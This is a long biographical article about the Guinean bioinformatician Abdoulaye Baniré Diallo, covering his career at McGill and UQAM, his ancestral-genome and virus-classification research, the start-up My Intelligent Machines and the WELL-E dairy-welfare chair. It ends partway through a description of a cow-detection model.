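# Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo: from Guinea to professor of bioinformatics and AI at UQAM

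## Education, academic posts and honours

Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo is a Guinean computer scientist. He teaches at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a French-language public university, and directs its bioinformatics laboratory. Most of his research applies computing to genetics, including the history of mammalian genomes and the classification of viruses. He co-founded the Montréal company My Intelligent Machines and has advised Guinea on its research policy.

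Bioinformatics is the use of algorithms and statistics to interpret biological data, above all DNA, RNA and protein sequences. A DNA molecule can be treated as a very long word in four letters (A, C, G and T, for the four bases), and much of the field consists of comparing such words. Diallo's doctoral thesis, *Inference of Insertion and Deletion Scenarios for Ancestral Genome Reconstruction* (2009), explains that stretches of DNA that descend from a common ancestor are called homologous, and that similar sequences often have similar functions. So a biologist with an unfamiliar gene can search a database for known genes that resemble it and get a first guess at what it does. This search is difficult because copying errors replace, delete and insert bases, and because a mammal's genome runs to billions of letters.

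In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. Suppose virologists have already sorted a few thousand virus sequences into types. A learning program looks for features that separate the types, then uses those features to classify unsorted sequences. Its answers depend heavily on the examples, so if a type is missing from them, the program may well assign a virus of that type to the wrong group. Diallo's group, the Laboratoire de bioinformatique de l'UQAM, uses both learned and hand-designed methods to interpret biological data.

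### From Guinea to McGill and MIT

Nearly all public information about Diallo's early years comes from *Abdoulaye Banire Diallo*, an undated profile by the Next Einstein Forum, the African science organisation that later made him a fellow. The profile is presumably based on his own account. He was born in Romania, where both his parents were doctoral students in mathematical fields. Both became university professors, and his mother was among the first Guinean women to hold a doctorate. Diallo gives both parents the title "Dr." in the acknowledgements of his thesis, which slightly supports this account.

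He went to school in Guinea, at the Collège Sainte-Marie in Dixinn, a district of Conakry, and at the Lycée Mahtar Mbow in the port town of Kamsar. His father gave him a computer when he was 11. According to the profile, he wrote his first paper, on how computers are organised, in 1992, when he was in the seventh grade. On Saturdays he went to the office of Bobo Barry, who taught him to program, and together they wrote routines for managing warehouse data.

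Diallo completed his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in eight years, according to the Forum. If he studied without a break until his doctorate in April 2009, he began university in about 2001. Vladimir Makarenkov, a computer scientist at UQAM, seems to have steered him into research. In his thesis, Diallo credits Makarenkov with interesting him in both the master's and the doctorate and thanks him for five years of help, which dates their connection to about 2004.

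It may be a little older. The publication list on his UQAM staff directory page, *Abdoulaye Banire Diallo*, starts with a 2003 conference paper by Makarenkov, Alix Boc and "A.B. Diallo" on detecting genes transferred between species. But the early entries are weak evidence for dates, because another A.B. Diallo, Alpha Boubacar, worked with the same group of collaborators, and a 2005 paper on the list has two authors with those initials.

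The doctorate is the best-documented step. Diallo spent three years in Mathieu Blanchette's laboratory at the McGill Centre for Bioinformatics, with Makarenkov as co-supervisor and a grant from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada. He worked on reconstructing the DNA of extinct ancestors from that of living species. The thesis's title page is dated January 2009, while the Forum dates the degree to April. The two dates are consistent, because a university examines a thesis before it grants the degree. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Abdoulaye Banire-Diallo*, an entry in a database of doctorates and their supervisors, has the same university and year but lists only Blanchette as adviser.

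After McGill, Diallo became a postdoctoral researcher under Manolis Kellis and Eric Alm in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was also a research associate of the Broad Institute, a genomics centre that MIT and Harvard founded. The Next Einstein Forum gives no start or end dates for either post. Its French biography for the 2018 gathering, *Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo*, also lists research posts at UQAM and McGill, without years.

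The UQAM directory does not give the year of Diallo's appointment either, but it lists the theses he supervised. The earliest is Mickaël Leclercq's 2012 master's thesis on small RNA molecules in wheat. A master's degree with a thesis usually takes about two years, so Diallo was probably supervising students at UQAM by 2010 or 2011. He would therefore have had little time for a long stay in Massachusetts, unless the posts overlapped.

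### The claim of a full professorship at 26

The Forum's English profile describes Diallo as "full professor at the age of 26". The age and the rank need separate treatment.

The age of 26 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the same profile. If Diallo already had the computer he got at 11 when he wrote his school paper in 1992, he was born in 1981 or earlier and was at least 27 when McGill granted his doctorate in April 2009. If he was 26 then, he was nine or ten at the end of 1992, which is very young for the seventh grade. One of the figures is probably wrong, and it could be the 1992 date. Someone who starts university at 18 and takes eight years to earn three degrees finishes at 26, so the profile would be consistent if the date of the school paper were off by two or three years.

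Even then, he would have had a tight timetable to finish the doctorate, go to MIT and take up a post at UQAM before turning 27. This could have happened if UQAM hired him as he was finishing the doctorate and the MIT stay was short, or if he held both posts at once, but no dated appointment supports it.

The rank is a bigger problem, because universities do not normally hire full professors straight from a doctorate. In North American English, a full professor ranks above an associate professor, who ranks above an assistant professor. The usual Québec titles for these ranks, from lowest to highest, are *adjoint*, *agrégé* and *titulaire*. *SPUL Echelles salariales 25 mai au 31 decembre 2026*, a pay scale from Université Laval in Québec City, starts an *adjoint* at step 3, an *agrégé* at step 7 and a *titulaire* at step 11. (Laval also has a lower grade, confusingly called *assistant*.)

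Under UQAM's *Critères et procédure pour la promotion* (2022), a promotion is a move to a higher salary category, from II to III or from III to IV, and does not involve the three titles. The professor applies with a file on teaching, research and service to the community, and chooses how to weight each. A committee grades each area A, B or C, and recommends promotion only for someone with at least two As and no C.

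The committee considers a professor's work since hiring or the last promotion, and for promotion from category III to IV it looks particularly for recognition outside the university. Category IV is UQAM's closest equivalent to a full professorship, and reaching it from category II takes two successful applications. These rules apply from 2022 and earlier ones may have differed, but it is hard to imagine that they allowed a new professor to earn both promotions within months.

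This also explains why the directory lists Diallo only as "Professeur". The word could apply to any category, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Forum's claim.

The phrase could be a mistranslation. French-speaking universities in Québec distinguish a *professeur régulier*, who holds a regular post, from substitutes and other temporary staff. SPUQAT's *Convention collective de travail*, the professors' agreement at a sister university in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, lists both "régulier" and "suppléant" as kinds of appointment. At UQAM the term also covers new professors. UQAM's *Critères institutionnels d'engagement* (2025), the entry requirements for regular posts, require candidates in computer science to have a doctorate in that field or a related one. A bioinformatician who finished his doctorate in 2024 introduces himself as a "professeur régulier" on another UQAM page.

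Someone translating "professeur régulier" into English might easily choose "full professor", meaning a professor with a regular post. Diallo would then have obtained a regular professorship at 26 or soon after, which is early but believable. However, no French text that calls Diallo a "professeur régulier" has turned up, and the Forum's French biography uses only "professeur", so the mistranslation is just a reasonable guess.

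The undated team page of the Laboratoire de bioinformatique de l'UQAM lists Diallo as "Associate professor". Its list of students probably dates from between 2019 and 2022, because it includes as doctoral candidates both Dylan Lebatteux, who completed his master's thesis in 2019, and Hayda Almeida, who completed her doctorate in 2022. If Diallo's title was accurate at that time, he was still one step below full professor some ten years after his doctorate, and the Forum's claim about his rank is wrong.

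That condition may not hold, though. UQAM's promotion rules do not use the title, so somebody chose it as an English equivalent, perhaps for category III. It is almost certainly not a translation of *professeur associé*, which in Québec normally means an outside scholar with an honorary tie. Diallo's entry also ends with placeholder Latin from a web template, so nobody seems to have proofread it. The title may also have been out of date.

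*Prof. Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo*, an entry in the online Guinean who's who Qui est qui en Guinée, repeats the claim but adds no support for it. The entry follows the Forum's profile nearly point by point and looks like a slightly altered retelling of it. It gives 26 as Diallo's age at both his doctorate and his full professorship, and it describes him as growing up in Romania, whereas the Forum mentions only his birth there.

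The evidence suggests that Diallo was appointed young, but there is no good reason to believe he held the highest rank at 26. None of these sources lists his current salary category or the years of any promotions.

### Honours

Diallo received his first award in 2006, while he was still a doctoral student. The International Federation of Classification Societies (IFCS), which brings together researchers who study how to sort data into groups, gave him and other researchers Chikio Hayashi Awards. Its newsletter described the award as a cash payment to help promising early-career researchers with the cost of attending its conference. The notice for that year's conference, held in Ljubljana in July, called the scheme a "travel fund for young researchers". The Forum's profile instead presents the award as a prize for his doctoral research.

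A committee led by Gunter Ritter still had to select the winners, and the conference volume included a paper by Diallo on estimating missing bases in DNA sequences. The award has changed a good deal since then, so its current terms are a poor guide to what it meant twenty years ago. The IFCS's *Chikio Hayashi Award* rules for 2026 allow at most two winners, who must be researchers aged 30 to 34 and who each receive $1,000 and a plaque.

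Diallo won the 2008 Springer prize for the best presentation in classification at a joint meeting of the French-speaking classification society and its Italian counterpart. UQAM's directory page lists the prize in Naples but the meeting in Caserta, just to the north. Neither the directory nor the Forum identifies the winning talk, but it was probably on human papillomaviruses, the subject of his papers in the proceedings.

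The sources disagree about the year of Diallo's teaching prize. UQAM's directory lists an excellence prize for teaching from the university's sciences faculty in 2015. The Next Einstein Forum lists an "early career UQAM Science Professor Excellence Award" in 2016, and the Guinean who's who lists a teaching award in the same year. UQAM's date is more reliable because the university gave the prize. These may have been two prizes, one for teaching and one for early-career professors, but the directory lists only one.

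Neither source explains the choice, but a later case gives some idea of how the faculty judges. NanoQAM's *2024 Prize of Excellence in Science for Professor Frenette* (2024), about a chemist who won in the teaching category, cites his students' course evaluations, which averaged 3.6 out of 4.

In 2016 Diallo also received a best paper award at the Machine Learning and Data Mining conference in New York. The directory and the Forum agree on the year, but neither identifies the paper. The other distinctions listed in the directory are an innovation prize related to his company and a 2018 Next Einstein Forum fellowship.

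### Present post

Diallo is a professor in UQAM's computer science department. In 2025, the latest year on his directory page, he taught an interdisciplinary seminar in bioinformatics and an introduction to research in computing. He also taught a course on artificial intelligence methods in bioinformatics in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The OACPS, the organisation of African, Caribbean and Pacific states, introduced him as professor of bioinformatics and artificial intelligence in its *Interview with Abdoulaye Baniré Diallo on artificial intelligence*. That description refers to the subjects he teaches and does not indicate his rank.

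The directory lists fifteen master's theses and three doctoral theses that he supervised at UQAM, with the doctoral theses dated 2018, 2022 and 2024. The Mathematics Genealogy Project adds a 2016 McGill doctorate by Leclercq, who also wrote the 2012 wheat thesis.

He belongs to UQAM's institute of environmental sciences and to CERMO-FC, a research centre for orphan diseases, which are so rare that drug companies have had little reason to work on them. CERMO-FC's *Abdoulaye banire Diallo* lists him as a regular member, with interests including ancestral genomes, virus classification and synthetic data. His laboratory is separately affiliated with PharmaQAM, UQAM's centre for pharmaceutical research.

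## Research on ancestral genomes, viruses and machine learning

In his doctoral work, Diallo studied how to infer which pieces of DNA each lineage gained or lost, which is one step in reconstructing the DNA of extinct animals. The method starts from a sequence alignment and a phylogenetic tree. The alignment is a table that places related DNA sequences in rows so that each column holds bases descended from the same ancestral base, with a gap where a species has no base. The tree shows how species or sequences descend from common ancestors.

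A gap in an alignment of two DNA sequences means that one lineage lost bases or the other gained them. Biologists can't tell which happened from two sequences alone, so they call either event an "indel", short for insertion or deletion. With more species and an evolutionary tree, some histories become much likelier than others. Diallo and his supervisors called finding the most likely history the indel maximum likelihood problem. They published an exact solution in *Finding Maximum Likelihood Indel Scenarios* (Diallo, Makarenkov and Blanchette, 2006) and added a faster approximate one in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Indel Maximum Likelihood Problem* (Diallo, Makarenkov and Blanchette, 2007).

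### A small example

In this invented example, species A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D. Their tree is written ((A,B),(C,D)). A segment of DNA is present in A, C and D but missing in B, and every indel has a probability of 0.01.

If the common ancestor of all four had the segment, a single deletion on B's branch explains the gap, with a probability of about 0.01. If the ancestor lacked it, two separate insertions must have produced matching DNA, one on A's branch and one on the branch leading to C and D. This has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the single deletion is about 100 times more likely.

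Diallo's method assumes that the alignment is correct and that bases in the same column share an ancestor, which rules out independent insertions in the same column. Ambiguity can still arise when, for example, a segment is present in species C and D but missing from A and B. One deletion before A and B split would explain this, but so would one insertion before C and D split. The two explanations are equally probable but differ on whether the oldest ancestor had the segment. Only a more distantly related species could help distinguish between them.

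### The model and the exact method

Real indels often cover several bases in a row, so the method can't treat each column separately. In the model, a deletion of $k$ bases on a branch of length $\lambda$ has the probability

$$(1-e^{-\psi\lambda})\;\alpha^{k-1}(1-\alpha)$$

The first factor is the chance that a deletion starts at a given position, which rises with the length of the branch. The rest is the chance that the deletion is exactly $k$ bases long. Insertions follow the same formula with their own parameters. Diallo set $\psi$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.9 for both insertions and deletions. With these values, the average indel is ten bases long, and a deletion starts at any position on a branch of length 0.2 with a probability of about 0.01. The likelihood of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of all the insertions, deletions and unchanged positions over every branch.

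The method finds the best history with a hidden Markov model, in which each visible item in a series depends on a hidden state and each hidden state depends on the one before. Here the visible items are the alignment's columns. A hidden state labels every branch of the tree with an insertion, a deletion or no change in that column. Three other labels mark branches that had no base to change, and keep track of any event under way so that it can resume some columns later. Starting a deletion multiplies the probability of a history by about 0.01, while extending one multiplies it by 0.9, so the model gives one long deletion a higher probability than several short ones.

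The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure for such models, works through the columns from left to right. For each state, it keeps only the most probable history that ends there, and after the last column it traces the best one back to the start. The forward-backward algorithm adds up the probabilities of all possible histories, which gives the probability that a particular ancestor had a base at a particular position.

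The difficulty is the number of states. Twelve species give a tree of 22 branches, and with six possible labels per branch, there are about 10¹⁷ combinations. Most of these are impossible, and only a few of the rest fit any given column. A column without gaps, for instance, fits only one state. But the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of species, and the thesis puts the practical limit of the exact method at 12 to 15 species.

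### The test and the shortcut

Diallo tested the method on the DNA around CFTR, the gene that causes cystic fibrosis when it is faulty. The data covered about 700,000 bases of human chromosome 7 and the matching regions in eleven other mammals, from the chimpanzee to the elephant. The alignment had a million columns, which he reduced to 123,917 regions by merging neighbouring columns with the same pattern of gaps. Most regions fitted fewer than 100 states, though 15 fitted more than 100,000. The exact search took seven hours on an Apple computer of the time.

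The heuristic, a shortcut without a guarantee of the best answer, saves time by dropping unpromising states as it goes. After each region it keeps only those whose score is within a chosen factor of the best one. In doing so it may discard a history that looks poor at one point but would have turned out best further on. Diallo measured the cost by comparing its reconstructions with the exact ones:

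| A state is dropped if it is less likely than the best by a factor of | Average states kept per region | Largest disagreement with the exact method, for any ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the best is kept) | 1.0 | 0.17% of columns |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.095% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 0.018% |
| 32 | 6.0 | 0.006% |
| 128 | 10.0 | 0.004% |
| 512 | 14.8 | none |

The heuristic ran about ten times faster than the exact method with a factor of 32, and about a hundred times faster with a factor of 8. With a factor of 8, it also processed a million-column alignment of 28 vertebrates in under two hours. The exact method can't run on that many species, so there was nothing to check that result against.

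### How accurate the reconstructions are

The table shows how often two versions of one method agree. Nobody has the DNA of a mammal from 75 million years ago, so Diallo judged accuracy indirectly, by comparing his reconstructions with those of an older algorithm. The two agreed on more than 99% of columns for nine of the eleven ancestors, but on 85% for the oldest, at the root of the tree. The data included no species outside the group, which caused the same tie at the root as in the small example.

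Using the forward-backward algorithm, 98% of positions in the common ancestor of primates, rodents, dogs, cows and bats also had a calculated probability above 99% of being reconstructed correctly. According to a footnote in the thesis, however, these probabilities were calculated on the assumption that the alignment, branch lengths and indel model are correct. The model fits short indels fairly well but long ones badly.

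The alignment is probably the biggest concern. In *Reconstructing large regions of an ancestral mammalian genome in silico*, Blanchette, Green and colleagues (2004) simulated the evolution of 20 mammals from an invented ancestor, so they knew the true ancestral sequence. Their reconstruction got about 98% of the bases right, and it made fewer than half as many errors when they used the true alignment instead of a computed one. Better treatment of indels leaves most alignment errors in place.

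In one chapter of his thesis, Diallo uses the total likelihood of all indel histories to score how well an alignment and a tree fit together. He simulated 50 sets of sequences at each of three lengths, aligned them with five programs and built trees from the results. In more than 80% of cases, the best-scoring alignment was also the most accurate, and the same was true of the trees. The score can only rank candidates for the same sequences, because it depends on the size of the data.

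He also put the method on the web as Ancestors 1.0. Users supply related sequences and a tree. The server aligns the sequences, infers the insertions and deletions, and then predicts the letter at each ancestral position, using colours to show the level of confidence. It does not find the matching regions in each genome or work out how they were arranged in the ancestor, which are earlier steps in a full genome reconstruction.

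### The claim to the "first framework"

The claim that Diallo "developed the first framework for ancestral genome reconstructions" during his doctorate is wrong as worded. It appears in the Next Einstein Forum's profile and, almost word for word, in Qui est qui en Guinée.

The 2004 paper by Blanchette and colleagues had already reconstructed 1.1 million bases of ancestral DNA around the same CFTR gene, from 19 living mammals. Their procedure followed the same steps of aligning the sequences, inferring the indels and then predicting the letters. For the indels they used a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the insertion or deletion that explains the most remaining gaps relative to its penalty. Diallo, whose supervisor was Blanchette, used this older algorithm for comparison and credits the 2004 work in his thesis. Before Diallo had finished, another group had also published a reconstruction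 across whole genomes in *Genome-wide nucleotide-level mammalian ancestor reconstruction* (Paten, Herrero and colleagues, 2008).

It is safer to say that Diallo and his supervisors were among the first to replace the greedy step with an exact search under an explicit probability model, for a given alignment and tree. A competing likelihood program, Indelign, appeared while he was still a doctoral student. The claim in his thesis that no previous method could measure uncertainty is also a little too strong, because the 2004 paper had estimated the confidence of each base from the look of the alignment around it. Diallo's advance was to calculate the uncertainty about indels from the model.

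*Algorithms to reconstruct past indels* (2025) notes that realistic versions of the indel reconstruction problem still have no exact polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The paper's simplified version allows only deletions. It also stresses the need to show uncertainty, because several histories are often equally good.

### CASTOR and the classification of viruses

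Diallo's interest in viruses also dates from his doctorate. One chapter of his thesis compares human papillomaviruses (HPV), some of which cause cervical cancer. He slid a window along their aligned genes to look for stretches that are similar in the cancer-causing types but different in the others. This approach needs an alignment, which is slow to compute for many genomes and unreliable for very different ones.

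CASTOR, a web platform from Diallo's UQAM laboratory, classifies viruses by simulating an older laboratory technique. The technique uses restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. The enzyme EcoRI, for example, cuts at GAATTC. Related viruses tend to have these cutting sites in similar places, so their DNA yields similar sets of fragments. CASTOR simulates the cuts of many enzymes and turns the results into a list of numbers for each viral sequence. A machine-learning program trained on viruses of known type then uses these lists to classify new ones.

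Remita, Halioui and colleagues (2017), in *A machine learning approach for viral genome classification*, presented CASTOR as an alternative to tools built for a single well-studied family of viruses. They compared seven learning algorithms on five classification tasks: two on HPV, one on hepatitis B, and two on HIV-1 subtypes, one using complete genomes and the other using fragments of the *pol* gene. The 2016 preprint reported true positive rates (the share of a group's members that the program assigns to that group) of 99% for both Alpha papillomavirus species and hepatitis B genotypes, and 98% for HIV subtypes. On HIV, CASTOR was competitive with REGA and COMET, two programs designed for that virus alone.

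Performing as well as specialised tools is a good result for a general one, but high scores on known types don't guarantee similar results on types missing from the training examples. The laboratory knew of this general problem, and UQAM's directory lists Galaxy-X, a separate program by Diallo for "open set" classification, where some cases may belong to no known class.

The software is probably also weaker on short sequences. In random DNA, a given six-letter sequence occurs about once every 4,096 bases, so a fragment of a thousand bases will contain no cutting site for most enzymes that recognise six letters. The software then has less information to use, which makes the *pol* fragments a harder test than whole genomes.

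Diallo's later work moved towards features suited to each dataset. CSAuthors, an index of computer science publications, lists his 2019 paper on extracting features from viral sequences without aligning them. It also lists a 2022 paper on KANALYZER, which looks for variations in the short DNA sequences that best separate one group from another.

### Variational models of sequence evolution

CASTOR sorts sequences but does not model how they evolved. Its first author, Amine Remita, took up that problem in his doctorate under Diallo, which he completed in 2024. Papers from this work include *EvoVGM* (2022), on a "deep variational generative model" for estimating evolutionary parameters, and *Prior Density Learning in Variational Bayesian Phylogenetic Parameters Inference* (2023).

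Such parameters include the lengths of a tree's branches and the rates at which one base replaces another. In his own thesis, Diallo took the branch lengths as given and set the indel rates by hand. A Bayesian method treats such quantities as unknown. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over their plausible values, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior. Most evolutionary models have no formula for the posterior, so researchers usually draw a very large number of samples from it, which can take a long time.

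Variational inference replaces the sampling with an optimisation. It chooses a simpler family of distributions $q$ and adjusts it to lie as close as possible to the true posterior. With $x$ for the sequences and $z$ for the unknown parameters, the program maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards parameter values that make the observed sequences probable. The second penalizes moving away from the prior $p(z)$. In a deep variational model, a neural network computes $q$ from the data. "Generative" means the model can also run forwards to produce artificial sequences.

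The 2023 paper is about the prior. Researchers often pick a standard distribution for convenience, and if it fits the data poorly, the penalty pulls the estimates in the wrong direction. Learning the prior's shape from the data reduces that risk. However, the result can then look more certain than it is, because the same data help to set both the prior and the conclusion.

Variational methods in general have a similar weakness. If the chosen family of distributions is too simple to match the true posterior, the answer will be inaccurate however long the program runs. These methods also commonly understate uncertainty. For small datasets, slow sampling is still a useful check.

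### The laboratory and its students

The Laboratoire de Bioinformatique de l'UQAM says it studies ancestral genomes, the evolution of genes within the tree of life, the effects of microRNAs (short molecules that regulate gene activity) and the link between papillomaviruses and cancer. The laboratory has also helped bring bioinformatics and AI together through workshops at large AI conferences, including one in Melbourne in 2017.

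Much of the work comes from students. CASTOR had six authors: Diallo, four people who wrote theses with him, and Abou Abdallah Malick Diouara, whom the laboratory's team page lists as a postdoctoral fellow. Remita's 2017 master's thesis, like CASTOR, was on machine learning for classifying biological sequences.

Besides Remita's, the doctoral theses listed on UQAM's page in March 2026 were Ahmed Halioui's (2018), on extracting the steps of an analysis from scientific texts, and Hayda Almeida's (2022), on finding groups of fungal genes that work together to make natural compounds. Three of the master's theses deal with viruses and three with small RNA molecules. Others are on drug resistance in breast cancer, fragile regions of the human genome and Hirschsprung's disease, a bowel disorder. Mouhamadou Moustapha Mbaye's 2019 thesis extends the reconstruction of ancestral sequences to genes that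 move between species, a transfer that an ordinary evolutionary tree can't represent.

The laboratory has also made teaching tools. One is Armadillo, which lets users chain together the steps of an evolutionary analysis. Diallo and four colleagues described it in a 2012 article, whose title gives "bioinformatics education" as one of the tool's purposes.

Diallo's recent publications focus less on genomes. Of the five that CSAuthors lists for 2025, only *In silico framework for genome analysis* is obviously about genomes. Two are about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One surveys ways of combining information for smart cities, and another is about detecting cows in farm images.

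The index lists at least 53 of his papers from 2006 to 2025, but the Next Einstein Forum had already credited him with more than 60 publications some years earlier. The index leaves out some of his work in biology, such as a 2011 paper in *Genome Research* on the ancestral primate version of XIST, a gene that helps to switch off one of a female's two X chromosomes. The Forum's figure may therefore be correct, but it can't be confirmed from the index.

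## A start-up for drug research and a chair for dairy farms

Outside his university laboratory, Diallo has worked on AI for drug researchers and dairy farmers. He founded My Intelligent Machines (MIMs) in Montréal in 2016 with Sarah Jenna and Mickaël Camus. Jenna, a biologist with her own laboratory at UQAM, became chief executive. Camus was in charge of technology and Diallo was chief scientist.

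### What the software did

The start-up MIMs sold software to biologists with omics data, which are large-scale measurements of an organism's genes, gene activity, proteins or other molecules. Many biologists collect such data but lack the skills to analyse them, so they hire a bioinformatician. *MIMs*, a 2017 promotional article by Microsoft about this user of its cloud service, puts the usual cost at about US$2,400 per study and the wait at four weeks or more.

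MIMs built its first product, MIMsOmic, to do this job automatically. A biologist uploaded a dataset, discussed the question with a chat program and started the analysis. According to Camus, the program interpreted the question and launched the necessary processes on Microsoft's servers. Jenna said the results came back the next morning as dashboards, which the user could also discuss with the program. They were describing an early test version, and MIMs planned the full launch for 2018.

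By 2019 the company was concentrating on stratification, which means dividing patients, animals or plants into groups that differ in a useful way, such as their response to a drug. In BetaKit's *AI startup My Intelligent Machines raises $2.6 million seed round*, Jenna said MIMs stood out for its use of "fat data", by which she presumably meant datasets with many measurements for each of a few subjects.

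Such data easily produce false leads. Suppose a hospital measures the activity of 20,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to how well chemotherapy works. A standard test with a 5% false-positive rate will link about 1,000 of them to the outcome by chance. A program that sorts patients by those genes will look accurate on these 100 patients but fail on the next 100, so it needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it.

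MIMs had two demonstration projects at the time. One was a clinical trial with Montréal's Jewish General Hospital to identify which patients with triple-negative breast cancer were most likely to benefit from chemotherapy. This type of cancer lacks the three receptors doctors commonly use to choose a targeted drug. In the other project, MIMs worked with a dairy consortium and Valacta, a Québec centre of expertise in milk production, to group cows so that farmers could get better recommendations and earn more.

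### Investors and awards

The 2019 round raised $2.6 million from six investors, including Desjardins Capital, Real Ventures and StandUp Ventures. Another $5 million followed in April 2021, mostly from the same investors. BetaKit's *Following a year of growth, healthtech startup My Intelligent Machines* puts the total raised by then at $8.1 million, which leaves about $500,000 from earlier funding.

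MIMs then had 36 employees and nine contracts, seven of them in Canada. Jenna, who hoped to triple the staff by 2023, said revenue had more than doubled in a year but did not give the amount. During the pandemic the company also worked on PandemIA, a system for finding groups at high risk from COVID-19 or from side effects of vaccines and treatments.

In November 2021 ADRIQ, a Québec association that promotes research and innovation, gave My Intelligent Machines (MIMs) its AI Innovation Award. This is presumably the innovation prize listed on Diallo's UQAM page. MIMs said in its announcement that it won for its software for finding drug targets and biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a response to treatment). Anges Québec had named MIMs its company of the year that June, but it was also an investor in MIMs, so that award is weaker evidence of quality.

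### The claims about speed

Jenna claimed in 2017 that the software could process data in two days instead of 30, at half the cost. In 2019 Michelle McBane, managing director of StandUp Ventures, which was investing in MIMs, told BetaKit that the software cut data processing from four weeks to hours. By June 2022 MIMs was advertising a month's work in a single day at a tenth of the cost.

No published test supports these figures. They are fairly believable as a comparison of waiting times, since software can start at once while an outside specialist has other clients. But a useful test would give both the same dataset and compare accuracy as well as time.

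The 2022 figures came with the launch of a product for cancer research. The product used gene activity data from 16,000 patients with more than 200 types of cancer, and an algorithm called GI2 that inferred how genes interact in a patient's tumour and immune system. Two genes interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. This was close to Jenna's university research on genetic interactions in a small worm.

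The company said the product predicted which patients would respond to new therapies with "more than two-times higher performance" than other methods. It did not name those methods or say how it measured performance, so it is unclear what the doubling means. In My Intelligent Machines' 2021 financing announcement, Jenna estimated that the software could save up to $500 million per drug, assuming fewer failures, faster approval and smaller trials. None of these three company announcements includes a result from the breast cancer or dairy project.

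### What became of MIMs

The June 2022 launch is the company's last dated sign of activity. No notice of a closure, sale or bankruptcy has turned up. The Org's *Sarah Jenna*, a profile in a business directory, lists her as a coach and instructor elsewhere from December 2022 and lists MIMs among her previous jobs. This suggests that she left or that the company wound down, but she may have taken a second job, or the profile may be wrong. Craft's *My Intelligent Machines*, an undated entry in another directory, still lists the company as "Active".

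It is even less clear whether Diallo is still the company's chief scientist or, if not, when he stopped. The last dated source that gives him that title is BetaKit's April 2021 article, and the announcements of the award and the cancer product do not mention him.

### A research chair for dairy cows

Diallo returned to dairy farming with the McGill–UQAM Research and Innovation Chair in Animal Welfare and Artificial Intelligence (WELL-E). The chair is a funded research programme that he leads with Elsa Vasseur, a McGill animal scientist who studies the behaviour and welfare of cattle. The two universities announced it on 19 April 2023.

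Vasseur held an earlier chair on the same subject from 2016 to 2021. According to Farmtario's *New research will look at dairy welfare and technology* (2023), that chair had a budget of $1.72 million and used records from 120 Québec farms to study how lameness and udder infections affected productivity and profit. WELL-E adds cameras, sensors and machine learning. It is also indirectly linked to MIMs, because its data supplier, the dairy network Lactanet, grew partly out of Valacta.

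Housing is part of the welfare problem. McGill University's *WELL-E* (2025) says over 70% of Canadian dairy farms still use tie stalls, which restrict cows' movement and contact with each other. Vasseur says from 2027 farmers may no longer keep cows tied all day, every day, and must give them at least an hour of movement. WELL-E is also studying how cows and farmers adapt when a farm gives up stalls.

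Farmers have a financial reason to take part. In McGill University's *AI for the well-being of cows and the wallets of breeders* (2024), Vasseur's research assistant Rachel Van Vliet explains that the most productive cows are not always the most profitable, because they fall ill more often. A cow also takes about two years to reach milking age, so a farmer who loses her early has had little time to recover the cost of raising her.

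### Two budgets

McGill University's *Joint Chair aims to leverage AI and IoT to improve animal welfare* (2023) gives WELL-E's funding as $5 million over five years. The money comes from a federal research council, Québec's economy ministry and five dairy organisations. But one of those organisations, Dairy Farmers of Canada, lists a budget of $4 million for 2022 to 2027 in *Research and Innovation Chair in Animal Welfare and Artificial Intelligence (WELL-E)*.

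The two periods are about the same length, so length does not explain the gap. A later cut is also unlikely, because McGill repeated the $5 million figure in November 2024, four months after Dairy Farmers of Canada last updated its page. Neither organisation explains the difference, but the smaller figure may cover only the main research project or leave out contributions of equipment and staff time.

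### From a camera to advice for the farmer

To give useful advice, a monitoring system first has to find each cow in an image and then follow her from one image to the next. This produces a record of each cow, which the system can use to measure how she walks, how long she lies down or where she holds her ears, and to look for changes.

If a cow that normally lies down for 11 hours a day starts lying down for 14 and taking shorter steps, she may be going lame, but new bedding or hot weather could also explain the change. The system needs other information to tell these causes apart, such as her milk records and the temperature in the barn. WELL-E's researchers therefore plan to build knowledge graphs, which are databases that store the links between things. A program could use them to match a cow in a video to her ear-tag number and milk records.

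Early warnings are difficult to get right because most cows are healthy on any given day. In a hypothetical herd of 200 cows, ten are going lame. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy cows will raise nine correct alarms and 19 false ones. A farmer who has to check 28 cows to find nine that are going lame may soon start ignoring the alarms.

Testing such warnings is also slow. Vasseur wants to detect problems before anyone can see them, so an expert looking at the cow that day cannot confirm the alarm. Researchers have to wait to see which cows fall ill, then count how many warnings were correct.

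### The cow-detection paper

WELL-E's clearest published result concerns the first step. In *AI-Powered Cow Detection in Complex Farm Environments*, Araújo, Rili and colleagues (2025) trained a program to draw a box around every cow in an image. Vasseur and Diallo are two of the seven authors. The data were 1,115 images from six cameras at McGill's Macdonald Campus farm, 871 of them taken indoors. Poor light, crowding, fences and distance made many of the cows hard to see.

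The team labelled 600 images by hand and used them to train a first detector. That detector drew boxes on more images, and a person corrected the boxes, which is faster than drawing every one by hand. The researchers put 803 images in the training set, 192 in a validation set for checks during development and 120 in the test set. They enlarged the training set with mirrored, rotated, cropped and recoloured copies.

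Their program combines YOLOv8, a widely used detector that finds and labels objects in a single pass, with an add-on called CBAM. Inside the detector, an image becomes a stack of grids, $F$, in which each grid (or channel) responds to a different visual pattern. CBAM reweights the stack in two steps:

$$F' = M_c(F)\otimes F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F')\otimes F'$$

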